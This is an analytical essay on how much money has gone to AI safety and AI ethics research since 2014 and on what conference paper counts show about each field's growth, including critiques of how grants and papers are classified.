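In 2014, the two organisations working on AI safety were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some explicit safety programme. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity to which Elon Musk had given $10 million, paid for much of the new academic work.

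Higher salaries account for part of the early growth in spending. Several important researchers moved from MIRI, FHI and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which paid much more. In Farquhar's accounts, a lightly funded researcher who made this move became about ten times more expensive without necessarily doing more research. He warned that spending by the companies might therefore overstate the field's growth. The totals also include activities that few people would call safety research, such as training in rational thinking, which might have made up over a tenth of the 2017 figure.

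His count leaves out mainstream computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Leaving them out is right only for the narrow sense of safety. It also means that a professor who had worked on verification for years and then took a safety grant would appear in the count as new effort.

The $40 million figure for 2019 comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2020), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million a year was spent on reducing the risk from AI. The wide range probably reflects how uncertain everyone was about the amount.

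Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The AI safety grants in its public database totalled about $307 million by mid-2023, around 12% of everything it had given. The yearly totals vary widely because it records each grant in full in the year it is awarded. An $11 million grant to a centre at Berkeley, for example, counts entirely towards 2021, although the money was to be spent over five years. In early 2025 the organisation invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

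The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given about $30 million to AI safety projects by mid-2023, including $13 million in a single round in the first half of that year. The FTX Future Fund listed about $32 million in safety grants in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it collapsed.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $80 million in 2022, 24 times what Farquhar found for the whole field in 2015. Corporate investment in AI grew tenfold over the same period, so funding for AI safety in the narrow sense probably grew faster than general AI funding. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because the 2022 figure leaves out companies and all other donors, including the FTX Future Fund. But the field was once small enough for two institutes to house, and its funding started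 from almost nothing, so a single wealthy donor could produce a very high growth rate.

Governments also put money into AI safety after ChatGPT was released. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, started a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget, and the American institute got $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Most of this money pays civil servants and contractors to test models. That is safety work, but only part of it is research that ends up in papers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took the more traditional route of awarding grants, with $20 million for research on safe learning systems over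 2023 and 2024.

### The new fortunes

Some of the largest sums on offer since 2025 come from the AI industry's own wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and holds a large stake in it, made what it calls an initial commitment of $25 billion across life sciences and "AI resilience". The AI resilience programme includes independent testing of models, industry standards and foundational safety research, but also protection against biological threats, including natural ones.

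Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. Some of this giving has started to appear in the company's accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes staff pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. The two excluded items therefore total about $2.3 billion, and the charitable part must be smaller, possibly much smaller.

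Press reports put Anthropic's target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At the lower figure, 1% of the company is worth $15 billion, nearly fifty times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by mid-2023. Nobody knows how much of its shareholders' wealth will go to safety and how much to other causes, such as malaria or universities. But when investors bid up the shares of an AI company, shareholders who care about safety can donate more to safety research elsewhere. If that happens on a large scale, general AI investment will have increased safety funding without any company or government deciding to spend a larger share of its budget on it.

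### Money aimed at ethics

No one seems to have compiled a yearly total for ethics, as Farquhar did for safety, partly because the money is harder to identify. A lawyer who writes about biased sentencing software may draw an ordinary university salary, and a foundation may pay for a study of warehouse algorithms from its labour programme. One can, however, list the programmes with AI ethics in their name or stated purpose.

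The first large one was the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund of January 2017. Its donors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation, gave $27 million, and it was based mainly at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. That is more than two and a half times the $10.5 million that Farquhar forecast for all safety spending in the same year, though the fund was to be spent over several years. Still, it shows that ethics, like safety, had rich donors early on.

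In 2019 the NSF and Amazon started a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each promised up to $10 million over three years, or less than $7 million a year between them. Timnit Gebru opened her own institute in December 2021, a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

The sums rose sharply in October 2025, when ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year initiative worth $500 million. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave to safety in 2022. However, the initiative also covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and it supports advocacy, journalism and the arts as well as scholarship. The foundations can also meet the total partly through their own grant programmes, some of which would have paid for similar work anyway. It is unclear how much of the $500 million will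 be new money for research on AI ethics, though a tenth would not be surprising.

### From a pledge to a payment

The OpenAI Foundation's commitments show how much a headline figure can differ from actual research grants. The foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025, and in March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Fortune (2026) describes the second promise as following the first and supporting similar causes. The $1 billion is better read as the initial pace of spending, at 4% of the commitment, than as new money that brings the total to $26 billion.

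Even that budget is a single sum for disease research, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and other programmes still to be announced. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million in a second wave.

| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, October 2025 | $25 billion | Life sciences and AI resilience, with no yearly amounts |
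| Plan for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes |
| First grants from the People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Community organisations |

The last row is 0.2% of the first, and those grants did not go to safety research. This doesn't make the pledge insincere, because the foundation's grants had totalled only $7.6 million in 2024 (Griffin, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*), and an organisation that size cannot sensibly give away billions within months. But a chart that showed $25 billion for "AI safety" in 2025 would be far too high, and anyone who used it to look for a matching jump in safety papers in 2026 would conclude that money has no effect.

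The same money can also be counted more than once when it passes through several organisations. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the NSF's $20 million for safe learning systems, so adding the two funders' own totals makes the programme appear to have cost $25 million. Longer chains allow more repeated counting. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to the Future of Life Institute, which passed some of it to a strategy centre that FHI helped to run. The donors, the institute and the centre could all honestly report that same sum. Farquhar listed it only under FHI, but still doubted that he had caught every case of double counting.

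The Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but universities take months to release money, so Farquhar assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Matching grants to papers by award date therefore overlooks a delay of a year before the research begins.

### One ratio, two definitions

What share of AI research money went to safety? Take 2022, and use for the total the two best research figures available, $20.6 billion for American businesses (from 2020) and $3.6 billion for the public agencies in the OECD study (from 2019). In the narrow sense of safety, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $80 million:

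$80 million ÷ $24.2 billion ≈ 0.3%.

No funder adds up its spending on safety in the broad sense, because agencies classify a grant for robust vision systems, for example, as computer vision. If funding is proportional to the number of papers, it can be estimated from the *Brainrot* count, which put about 9% of conference papers in the broad category in 2022. 9% of $24.2 billion is about $2.2 billion, which is 27 times the estimate under the narrower definition.

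Both percentages are rough. The total behind the 0.3% is out of date and leaves out most of the world's companies, which makes the share too high, while the missing donors and company safety teams make it too low. The 9% depends on an assumption that may well be wrong, since much business research never leads to a paper and the part that does may be unusually academic. But no plausible correction would eliminate the 27-fold gap between the two. The choice of total also matters. Dividing the same $80 million by the $253 billion of corporate investment in 2022 lowers the share to 0.03%. People who want safety to look underfunded tend to use investment as the total, and those who want it to look well funded can use the broad definition.

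### A third for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research lagged far behind capabilities, and cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

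A fixed share of the research budget, like the one the Human Genome Project set aside for ethics, has an advantage over a fixed sum because it grows with the budget, without anyone having to argue for the money again.

How large an increase the proposal requires depends on how safety is defined. Reaching a third would mean multiplying safety's share by about a hundred if it starts at 0.3%, but by less than four if it starts at 9%. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also include ethical use, so a company could count its fairness and privacy work and start even closer to a third.

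That makes the risk of relabelling the most serious practical objection. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects, but also makes it a product people will pay for. A company that had to report spending one-third on safety could get much of the way there by counting such work, and the *Safetywashing* results suggest that many standard tests would not detect this. An outside auditor with an agreed list of what counts would help, but that list would be hard to write, as the disputes over robustness and interpretability show.

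There may also be too few experienced people to spend a third of OpenAI's research budget well in a year. For 2025, a third is $6.4 billion, about 20 times everything that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by mid-2023. Farquhar saw a smaller version of this problem in 2017, when budgets for strategy and policy work lagged behind those for technical research, probably because nobody had worked out how to train people for strategy and policy work. The shortage is a reason to phase a share in, but only a weak reason not to have one, because people will not train for jobs that don't exist.

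Whether a laboratory meets the one-third target also depends on whether the third is measured by headcount or by spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory spends $4 billion on research computing and $1 billion on researchers. If a third of its researchers work on safety and use a tenth of the computing, safety gets $333 million in salaries and $400 million in computing, or about 15% of the budget. The laboratory has then met the target by headcount but is less than halfway there by spending. It could close the gap by hiring more safety researchers or by running larger safety experiments, and both would count equally toward a spending target, even if the experiments were not worth running.

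Some safety questions need huge amounts of computing and others need only philosophical work, so there is no reason why the right share should be one-third, or the same at every company. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues chose a round number to make safety spending comparable with capabilities spending. Their demand is clear, but making it a rule would require companies to publish safety spending as a separate line in their accounts, and OpenAI's four cost lines for 2025 do not include one.

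## Counts of ethics and safety papers

Papers are easier to count than dollars because conferences and journals publish lists of everything they accept. It is harder to decide which papers are about ethics or safety. Depending on how they are classified, safety's share of AI research has either risen slowly in recent years or grown more than tenfold.

### The 2% estimate

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an early attempt to measure the share of AI research devoted to safety, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, an estimated 2% of the total. Safety research grew 315% over that period. The search covered a database of hundreds of millions of articles but included only those with an English title or abstract. The fast-growing clusters included data poisoning, explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so many of the 30,000 articles would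 count as ethics under a narrower definition of safety.

A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* shifted the period to 2018–2023. The number of articles rose to about 45,000, growth was 312%, and the share was again about 2%. ETO had trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit its broad definition, but the model sometimes included articles that didn't.

Safety's share could have changed from year to year while averaging 2% in both periods, because each period covers six years and they have five years in common. Yearly safety output grew by 315%, more than quadrupling, so its share must have risen unless AI research as a whole grew at least as much.

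The newest data, on ETO's *AI safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024 and allow a rough update. The 11,829 articles with an American author make up 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of all English-language AI articles, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%. Some of the increase may be real, but ETO also revised its database in the meantime, and all these inputs are rounded.

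### Two narrow counts

More recent counts use language models to read every title and abstract. One from 2026 sorted 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, into four classes: safety of highly capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and everything else. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The model's reasoning for each paper is published, so anyone can dispute a label, but the summary of the count gives no error rate.

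Silva and Oduro's count, from November 2026, covers more conferences and includes more checks. They collected 69,344 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: four for machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three for language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three for ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They dropped 54 that had no usable abstract and analysed the other 69,290. A cheap model first sorted these into four classes, with instructions to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure, which left 8,374 candidates. A model with a longer prompt then scored how central the ethics or safety concern was to each candidate. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which the concern was minor, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

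| | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Growth | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold | 100% | 100% |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold | 0.5% | 6.4% |

If both topics had kept their 2020 shares of conference papers, the 2025 conferences would have had 923 ethics papers and 99 safety papers. Growth in the size of the conferences would therefore account for about two-thirds of the increase in ethics papers (605 of 895) and only 5% of the increase in safety papers (65 of 1,248). The rest of each increase reflects growth in the topic's share.

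General funding could therefore explain most of the growth in ethics papers without anyone's priorities having changed. The growth in safety papers also required AI researchers, or the people joining them, to become much more likely to write about safety.

Most of the increase came after 2023. Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025. The three-conference count also rises sharply between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Silva and Oduro's ten conferences include all three, the two counts use nearly the same four classes, and both teams used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

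### How much to trust "38-fold"

To test their labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Google's Gemma, repeat the work on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety. On whether the concern was central enough, they agreed 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most candidates pass that test, so two models that guessed would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

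kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.89 for the first decision but only 0.46 for the second, which implies that the models would have agreed on the second about 72% of the time by chance.

One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's original label in 96 cases. In the 34 disputes over whether a concern was central, the researcher agreed with the original label 29 times. Nobody reviewed the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared are still in the data.

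The weaker of the two decisions greatly affects the headline figure. Before that step, the safety share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. Silva and Oduro take this as evidence that the trend is real, and they are right about the trend, since safety gains about six points either way. But without that step, the share rises from roughly 2% to roughly 8%, instead of from 0.5% to 6.4%. The share then grows about fourfold instead of 13-fold, and the number of papers about tenfold instead of 38-fold.

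The reviewer's verdicts suggest that the stricter count is closer to the truth. But a growth multiple based on only 34 safety papers in 2020 is unreliable. If the models missed another 34 that year, the true growth was 19-fold. It is safer to describe the growth as "from almost nothing to about 6%" than to give a multiple.

### Broader definitions, slower growth

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard counted safety papers by keyword at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. Their list included "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", as well as words for particular problems, such as "fairness", "truthful" and "fake news". By this count, safety papers rose only from about 9% of papers in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. They narrowed some search terms after looking at the results, but there were too many papers to check the matches by hand. They say they care more about general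 trends than exact numbers.

Silva and Oduro's yearly figures leave 126 safety papers under the narrow definition for 2021 and 2022 combined, so between 2022 and 2025 the number grew at least tenfold and the share more than quadrupled. The share under the broad definition grew by a third over the same three years.

Part of the gap comes from a change in what AI researchers study. *Brainrot* reports about 900 papers on generative AI in 2022 (15% of the total) and about 9,000 in 2025 (50%), also a tenfold increase. Silva and Oduro count robustness research as safety only when it concerns language models or agents, so a researcher who tricked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would enter their safety count without changing interests much. A broad count would have included that researcher all along. Some of the growth in the narrow count therefore reflects the field's move to language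 models and would probably have happened without safety funding.

Keyword searches also pick up many irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had already labelled. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%, and the ethics keywords found 80% with a false-positive rate of 56%. They had a language model recheck all 11,831 matches, and it kept 6,442. It rejected about two-thirds of the matches from the language-processing conferences. Two people who judged 120 of the model's decisions agreed with 109 and 113 of them, respectively. *Brainrot* does not recheck its matches, so its 9% and 12% could both be well above the true broad share.

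Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro, counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics from 2020 to 2025. Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers for those years. The two counts differ mostly on safety, so ethics counts from different studies are much easier to compare than safety counts. Silva and Oduro compared labels on the papers that appear in both studies. They had classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but 31% of the safety papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

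Stanford HAI's AI Index combines the two fields under the name "responsible AI". Stanford HAI searched papers from six conferences for keywords and found 329 matches in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers (up from 162 in 2019), followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. A paper can count under more than one topic. Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

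This search seems to miss many relevant papers. It labels only 67% of papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES as responsible AI, although both conferences are devoted to that subject. In Silva and Oduro's figures, about 88% of the 2025 papers at the three ethics conferences they studied fall under either ethics or safety. The search could still measure the trend correctly if it missed the same fraction every year, but that is hard to count on because safety researchers' vocabulary has changed a lot since 2019.

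| Count | What it includes | Method | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow safety | Language model | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026) |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow safety | Language model with a second check | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| Silva and Oduro | Ethics | The same | 4.6% (2020) | 6.0% (2025) |
| *Brainrot* | Broad safety, including fairness and factual accuracy | Keywords | About 9% (2022) | About 12% (2025) |
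| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI at general conferences | Keywords | About 8% (2019) | About 8% (2025) |

An algorithm can also group papers that use similar language, which avoids the need to choose a definition. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics this way. Safety and robustness topics grew most steeply, which supports the narrow counts because the algorithm had no preset definition of safety. However, the data are missing many papers from 2020, the first year. They contain only 264 papers for that year from the group of conferences that includes NeurIPS, which alone accepted 1,898. Growth measured from 2020 would therefore be far too high, but the main comparison of topics avoids this problem by using the two years up to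 2025.

There is much less evidence for the years before 2019. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that defines AI safety broadly, found increasing growth in the safety literature since 2016, including a lot of work on how systems can learn by trial and error without doing damage. It assumes the spread of deep learning was partly responsible. Totals for the whole field are also less reliable for those years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports tenfold growth from 2014 to 2024, which is slightly too high because IJCAI, one of the five conferences it covers, did not take place in 2014.

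Comparing countries could help test the influence of funding, since most of the large safety donors and many of the leading laboratories are American. On ETO's broad definition, safety articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while those with Chinese authors grew by 365%. This doesn't fit the idea that American safety funding drove growth in the broad count. But the country data are erratic. Stanford HAI counted 788 responsible AI papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024, then 394 and 812 in 2025. A reversal that large in one year makes explanations based on funding look premature, and a change in how the data record authors' employers seems at least as likely.

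### Did safety displace ethics?

Across Silva and Oduro's ten venues, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers was higher in 2025 than in 2020. Ethics and safety papers together rose from 5.1% of the total to 12.4%. The growth in safety's share therefore displaced other AI research, not ethics research.

Ethics researchers were publishing more than ever in 2025, but their share of all ethics and safety papers had fallen from 90% in 2020 to 49%. Someone who looks only at these shares may well conclude that safety research displaced ethics research.

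The gap is wider at the seven mainstream machine learning and language processing venues, which published 1,255 safety papers (6.4% of their total) and 836 ethics papers (4.2%) in 2025. Silva and Oduro say that the ethics share at these venues "fell to 4.2%", which sounds like displacement at the conferences that matter most for AI researchers' careers.

In 2020–2022, 40% of ethics papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. If that was also true in 2020 alone, the mainstream venues published about 190 ethics papers that year, or roughly 3% of their total. Their ethics share would then have risen from 3% to a peak above 4.2% before falling. That fall is the best evidence in these data that safety displaced ethics, because safety was growing quickly at the same conferences. But the share would also have fallen if ethics researchers had kept publishing at the same rate while the conferences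 added many papers on language models.

The share of ethics papers published at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. However, almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two mainstream conferences, are about privacy, which often means mathematical methods for protecting data. FAccT and AIES, two of the ethics conferences, publish much more on governance, accountability and participation. The number of papers on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while their share of ethics research stayed the same. The three ethics conferences published 55% of these papers, but only 2.5% of all the papers.

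Fairness research has probably kept growing since 2023, although the evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI counted 212 fairness papers in 2023 and 462 in 2025. Silva and Oduro found that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout that period, while the number of papers at their ten venues nearly doubled. But *Whose fairness?* (2026), which sorted 692 papers on fairness and bias by hand, found little growth over the same two years, with 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023 and 156 from 2025.

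All these counts could miss two kinds of displacement. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money. Some researchers may also have continued similar work under a new heading. A researcher who starts to present social bias in language models mainly as a safety problem, for example by testing a chatbot's guardrails, moves from Silva and Oduro's ethics count to their safety count. Silva and Oduro think that money and political influence helped safety overshadow ethics, but their count has no funding data to test this.

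### What safety papers are about

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, and interpretability is the largest of the three. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and alignment training means training a model to behave as its developers intend. The same three topics are near the top in the three-conference count.

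| Main topic of the paper | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Supervising systems whose work is hard to check | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
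| Containing a model that may be hostile | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risks | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

The bottom four topics are closest to the catastrophes that donors often cite as their reason for funding safety research. They account for 28 papers at the ten conferences (1.3%) and 101 at the three (4.3%).

The count of 28 papers leaves out some work related to catastrophic risk, because the table gives each paper one main topic. A method for finding signs of deception inside a model, for example, may be counted as interpretability. Many people work on interpretability and alignment training because they fear losing control of future systems, but the same work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell, and readers can seldom tell from an abstract which reason mattered. The narrow definition is based on the subject of the research, whatever the motive. A donor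 who wanted more research on biological risks in particular would find very little of it at these conferences.

The mix of topics has also changed. In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about how models work. By 2025 only a third were, and most were about attacking models or restricting what they do. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal goal-seeking system would reason, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, even though the number of papers went from 6 to about 8. Researchers don't seem to have abandoned the topic, but almost all of the new ones chose something else.

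Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. About 1% of safety papers use human participants, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers, and 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores. Experiments scored this way need computing power and access to models more than they need fieldwork, which is one reason to expect safety research to respond to different kinds of funding than ethics research does.

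### What the conferences miss

All the conference counts leave out preprints that never reach a conference, and Silva and Oduro also exclude journals, workshops and industry reports. These gaps, and the absence of blog posts, matter more for safety than for ethics. Tests for dangerous capabilities often appear in the reports that companies release with new models, so a count of 11 conference papers is a poor measure of how much of that work is done.

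Every count, including ETO's, omits unpublished company research, and there is no good way to estimate how much of it exists. Companies have become less open in some respects. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. If safety teams have also been publishing less, the counts understate recent growth.

Another bias works in the opposite direction and inflates the growth. By 2016, Farquhar had found more than 50 organisations with some explicit safety programme, yet the three leading conferences accepted only nine narrow safety papers in 2019. Many people in the field were evidently writing for other venues or having their papers rejected. As safety became respectable, authors had more reason to submit to the big conferences, and reviewers probably had less reason to object. Some of the rise from 34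 papers to 1,282 must therefore be work that would once have been published elsewhere or rejected, though it is hard to believe that a field so small in 2019 was already producing hundreds of such papers a year.

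## Did research priorities move with the budgets?

Between 2016 and 2023, official American strategy put increasing weight on "trustworthy AI". US agencies use the term for AI that is robust and interpretable, respects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control, so it covers safety in the broad sense and part of ethics. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, found no corresponding growth in the share of NSF grant money going to research on these subjects.

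### Sorting 500 grants

The analysts started with the NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. They searched its awards for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", keeping the search broad to miss as little AI research as possible. The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and classified each grant by its main purpose.

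| Main purpose | What the analysts put there | Share of AI money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Systems that stay reliable with unfamiliar or hostile inputs | About 6% |
| Interpretability | For example, finding out which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program | About 2% |
| Fairness | Less biased models, but not efforts to include under-represented researchers | About 2% |
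| Privacy | Models that learn without exposing private data | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| Capabilities and applications | Better performance, shared computing clusters, and AI as a tool for other sciences | The rest |
| Not about AI | Grants that the wide search picked up by mistake | Left out |

The first four rows together accounted for 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funding each year, with no visible trend. Including grants for which trustworthy AI was only a second or third aim raises the five-year share to about 18%.

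The yearly total isn't quite consistent with its parts. If robustness, interpretability and fairness together stayed at about 10%, the rise in privacy should have lifted the total from about 11% to 16%. Either the other three fell slightly, or the total did rise but the increase wasn't visible because of noise in the data.

Most of this money probably came through broad competitions, in which researchers have more freedom to propose their own topics, rather than from programmes devoted to trustworthy AI. Those programmes cost about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million that the whole NSF spent on AI research. Even if the computing directorate controlled only half of the $800 million, they would make up just 5% of its AI budget, well short of the 10–15%. The share therefore reflects what computer scientists wanted to study and what reviewers approved, perhaps more than the priorities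 in the national strategy.

### How large a change the sample could have missed

A sample of this size can easily miss a change. If a share p of all AI grants deals with trustworthy AI, and the sample contains n AI grants, the typical error from the luck of the draw is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If p is 12.5%, the middle of the range, and n is 100, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a measured share of 12.5% is compatible with a true share from 6% to 19%. When two years are compared, both years' shares have this error, so the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large. The share would have had to change by about 9 points between 2018 and 2022 to be distinguishable from chance.

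The analysts removed grants that were not about AI after drawing the sample, so the true sample size was probably well below 100. They don't state how many grants remained. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come* reports about 500 new AI projects across the whole agency in fiscal 2023, while the analysts' search returned about 1,000 grants a year from one directorate. This suggests that perhaps half of the sample, or less, was about AI.

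| AI grants in each year's sample | 95% margin for one year | Smallest change from 2018 to 2022 that stands out | Chance of missing a true rise from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.5 points | 9 points | About 50% |
| 50 | ±9 points | 13 points | About 70% |

So if the share of trustworthy AI doubled, the sample would quite likely show no clear change. Fitting a line through all five years lowers the chance of missing a doubling only a little, to roughly 40% with 100 grants a year and 65% with 50.

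Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat all grants as equal in size, while the study measures shares of money. If a hypothetical year's sample had 49 grants of $500,000 and one of $10 million, the large grant would be 2% of the sample but 29% of the money. The result would then depend heavily on whether the random draw included that grant.

The average level is more reliable, because the five years combined include 250 to 500 AI grants, which gives a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. The rise in privacy research is less certain than it looks. If the sample had contained one privacy grant out of 100 in 2018 and six out of 100 in 2022, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight. The analysts also tracked four topics, which made it more likely that at least one would jump by chance. In their summary, they report a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, which the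 Federation of American Scientists could not explain.

Another problem is that most of the growth Silva and Oduro found in safety's share of papers came after 2023, when the NSF sample had already ended. Up to 2022, neither the budget share nor the share of safety papers had moved much, so the data from those years can't show whether researchers follow the money.

Researchers could now classify every grant instead of a sample, which would remove the sampling error and extend the series past the release of ChatGPT. *Identifying Information Technology Research Trends through Text Mining of NSF Awards* (2025) draws on 50,780 abstracts from the same directorate, going back to 1985, and Silva and Oduro used language models to process more abstracts than that.

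Federal notices inviting grant applications show what agencies wanted before anyone applied. Comparing them with awards could show whether work on trustworthy AI grew when agencies requested it or when researchers proposed it unprompted. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) collected 40,514 of these notices from 2009 to 2024, searched them for AI terms and checked the matches by hand. It found AI-related grants that spending records miss.

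### European budgets

*How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, a study by the research group Eticas for the European AI & Society Fund, examined the EU's calls for proposals from 2007 to 2020. Only 30.3% of the calls related to AI mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics, and the EU tended to treat these as separate areas of study rather than as part of all AI research.

Warso and Baumgartner (2025), in *Putting money where your mouth is?*, studied projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which had assigned €36.8 billion of its €95.5 billion by September 2024. They sorted the projects by their keywords in the EU's database. A program compared each keyword with a hand-labelled list, looking first for exact matches, then for partial matches, and finally for words with nearly the same meaning. Of the AI projects, 3.93% also fell under "trust".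 Projects with any ethics keyword received 2.70% of Horizon money, but that figure covers every science, so it includes medical ethics and much else.

The 30% of calls and the 4% of projects are hard to compare, because a call can mention ethics in one sentence, whereas a project counts only if one of its few keywords does. The two figures also come from periods that don't overlap, and neither study gives a yearly series. The drop therefore doesn't establish that good intentions disappeared before the money went out, although Warso and Baumgartner do think that mentions of trustworthy AI in the programme's documents mostly serve to tick boxes. The 3.93% also can't be compared with the American 10–15%, because it is a share of projects rather than money and nobody read the abstracts.

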